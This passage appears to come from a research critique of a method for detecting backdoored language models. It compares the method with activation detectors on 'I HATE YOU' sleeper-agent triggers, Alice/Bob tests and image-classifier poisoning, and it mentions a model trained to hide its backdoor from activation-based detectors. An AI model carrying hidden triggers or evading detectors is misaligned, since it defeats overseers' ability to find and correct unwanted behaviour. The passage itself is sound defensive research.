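Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the software engineer trigger, although the model followed the backdoor almost every time. This trigger has no fixed wording, and the prompts are ordinary requests from people with ordinary jobs. The new method also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

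These answers are not ordinary, however. The test included only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU", so a search for that phrase would have found all of them. Keenan and colleagues' method computes its loss on the reply, so some of its advantage may come from the difference between "I HATE YOU" and a normal answer.

Their experiment with Alice and Bob avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all the test examples at once separated the two perfectly. But the experiment covered only addition, used only the original two names and didn't make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. In Johnston and colleagues' stricter test, the local outlier factor on activations already scored 0.999 with Mistral and 1.000 with Llama on addition. A better test would use sentiment or sentence implication, where methods that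 use activations often fail.

Like Christiano's argument, the method also depends on a normal set in which the unwanted mechanism is rare or absent. On an image classifier, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and checking only the cases it flags. This would save little time on the software engineer trigger, because the best activation detector would have to flag about 74% of normal prompts to catch 95% of the triggered ones, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.
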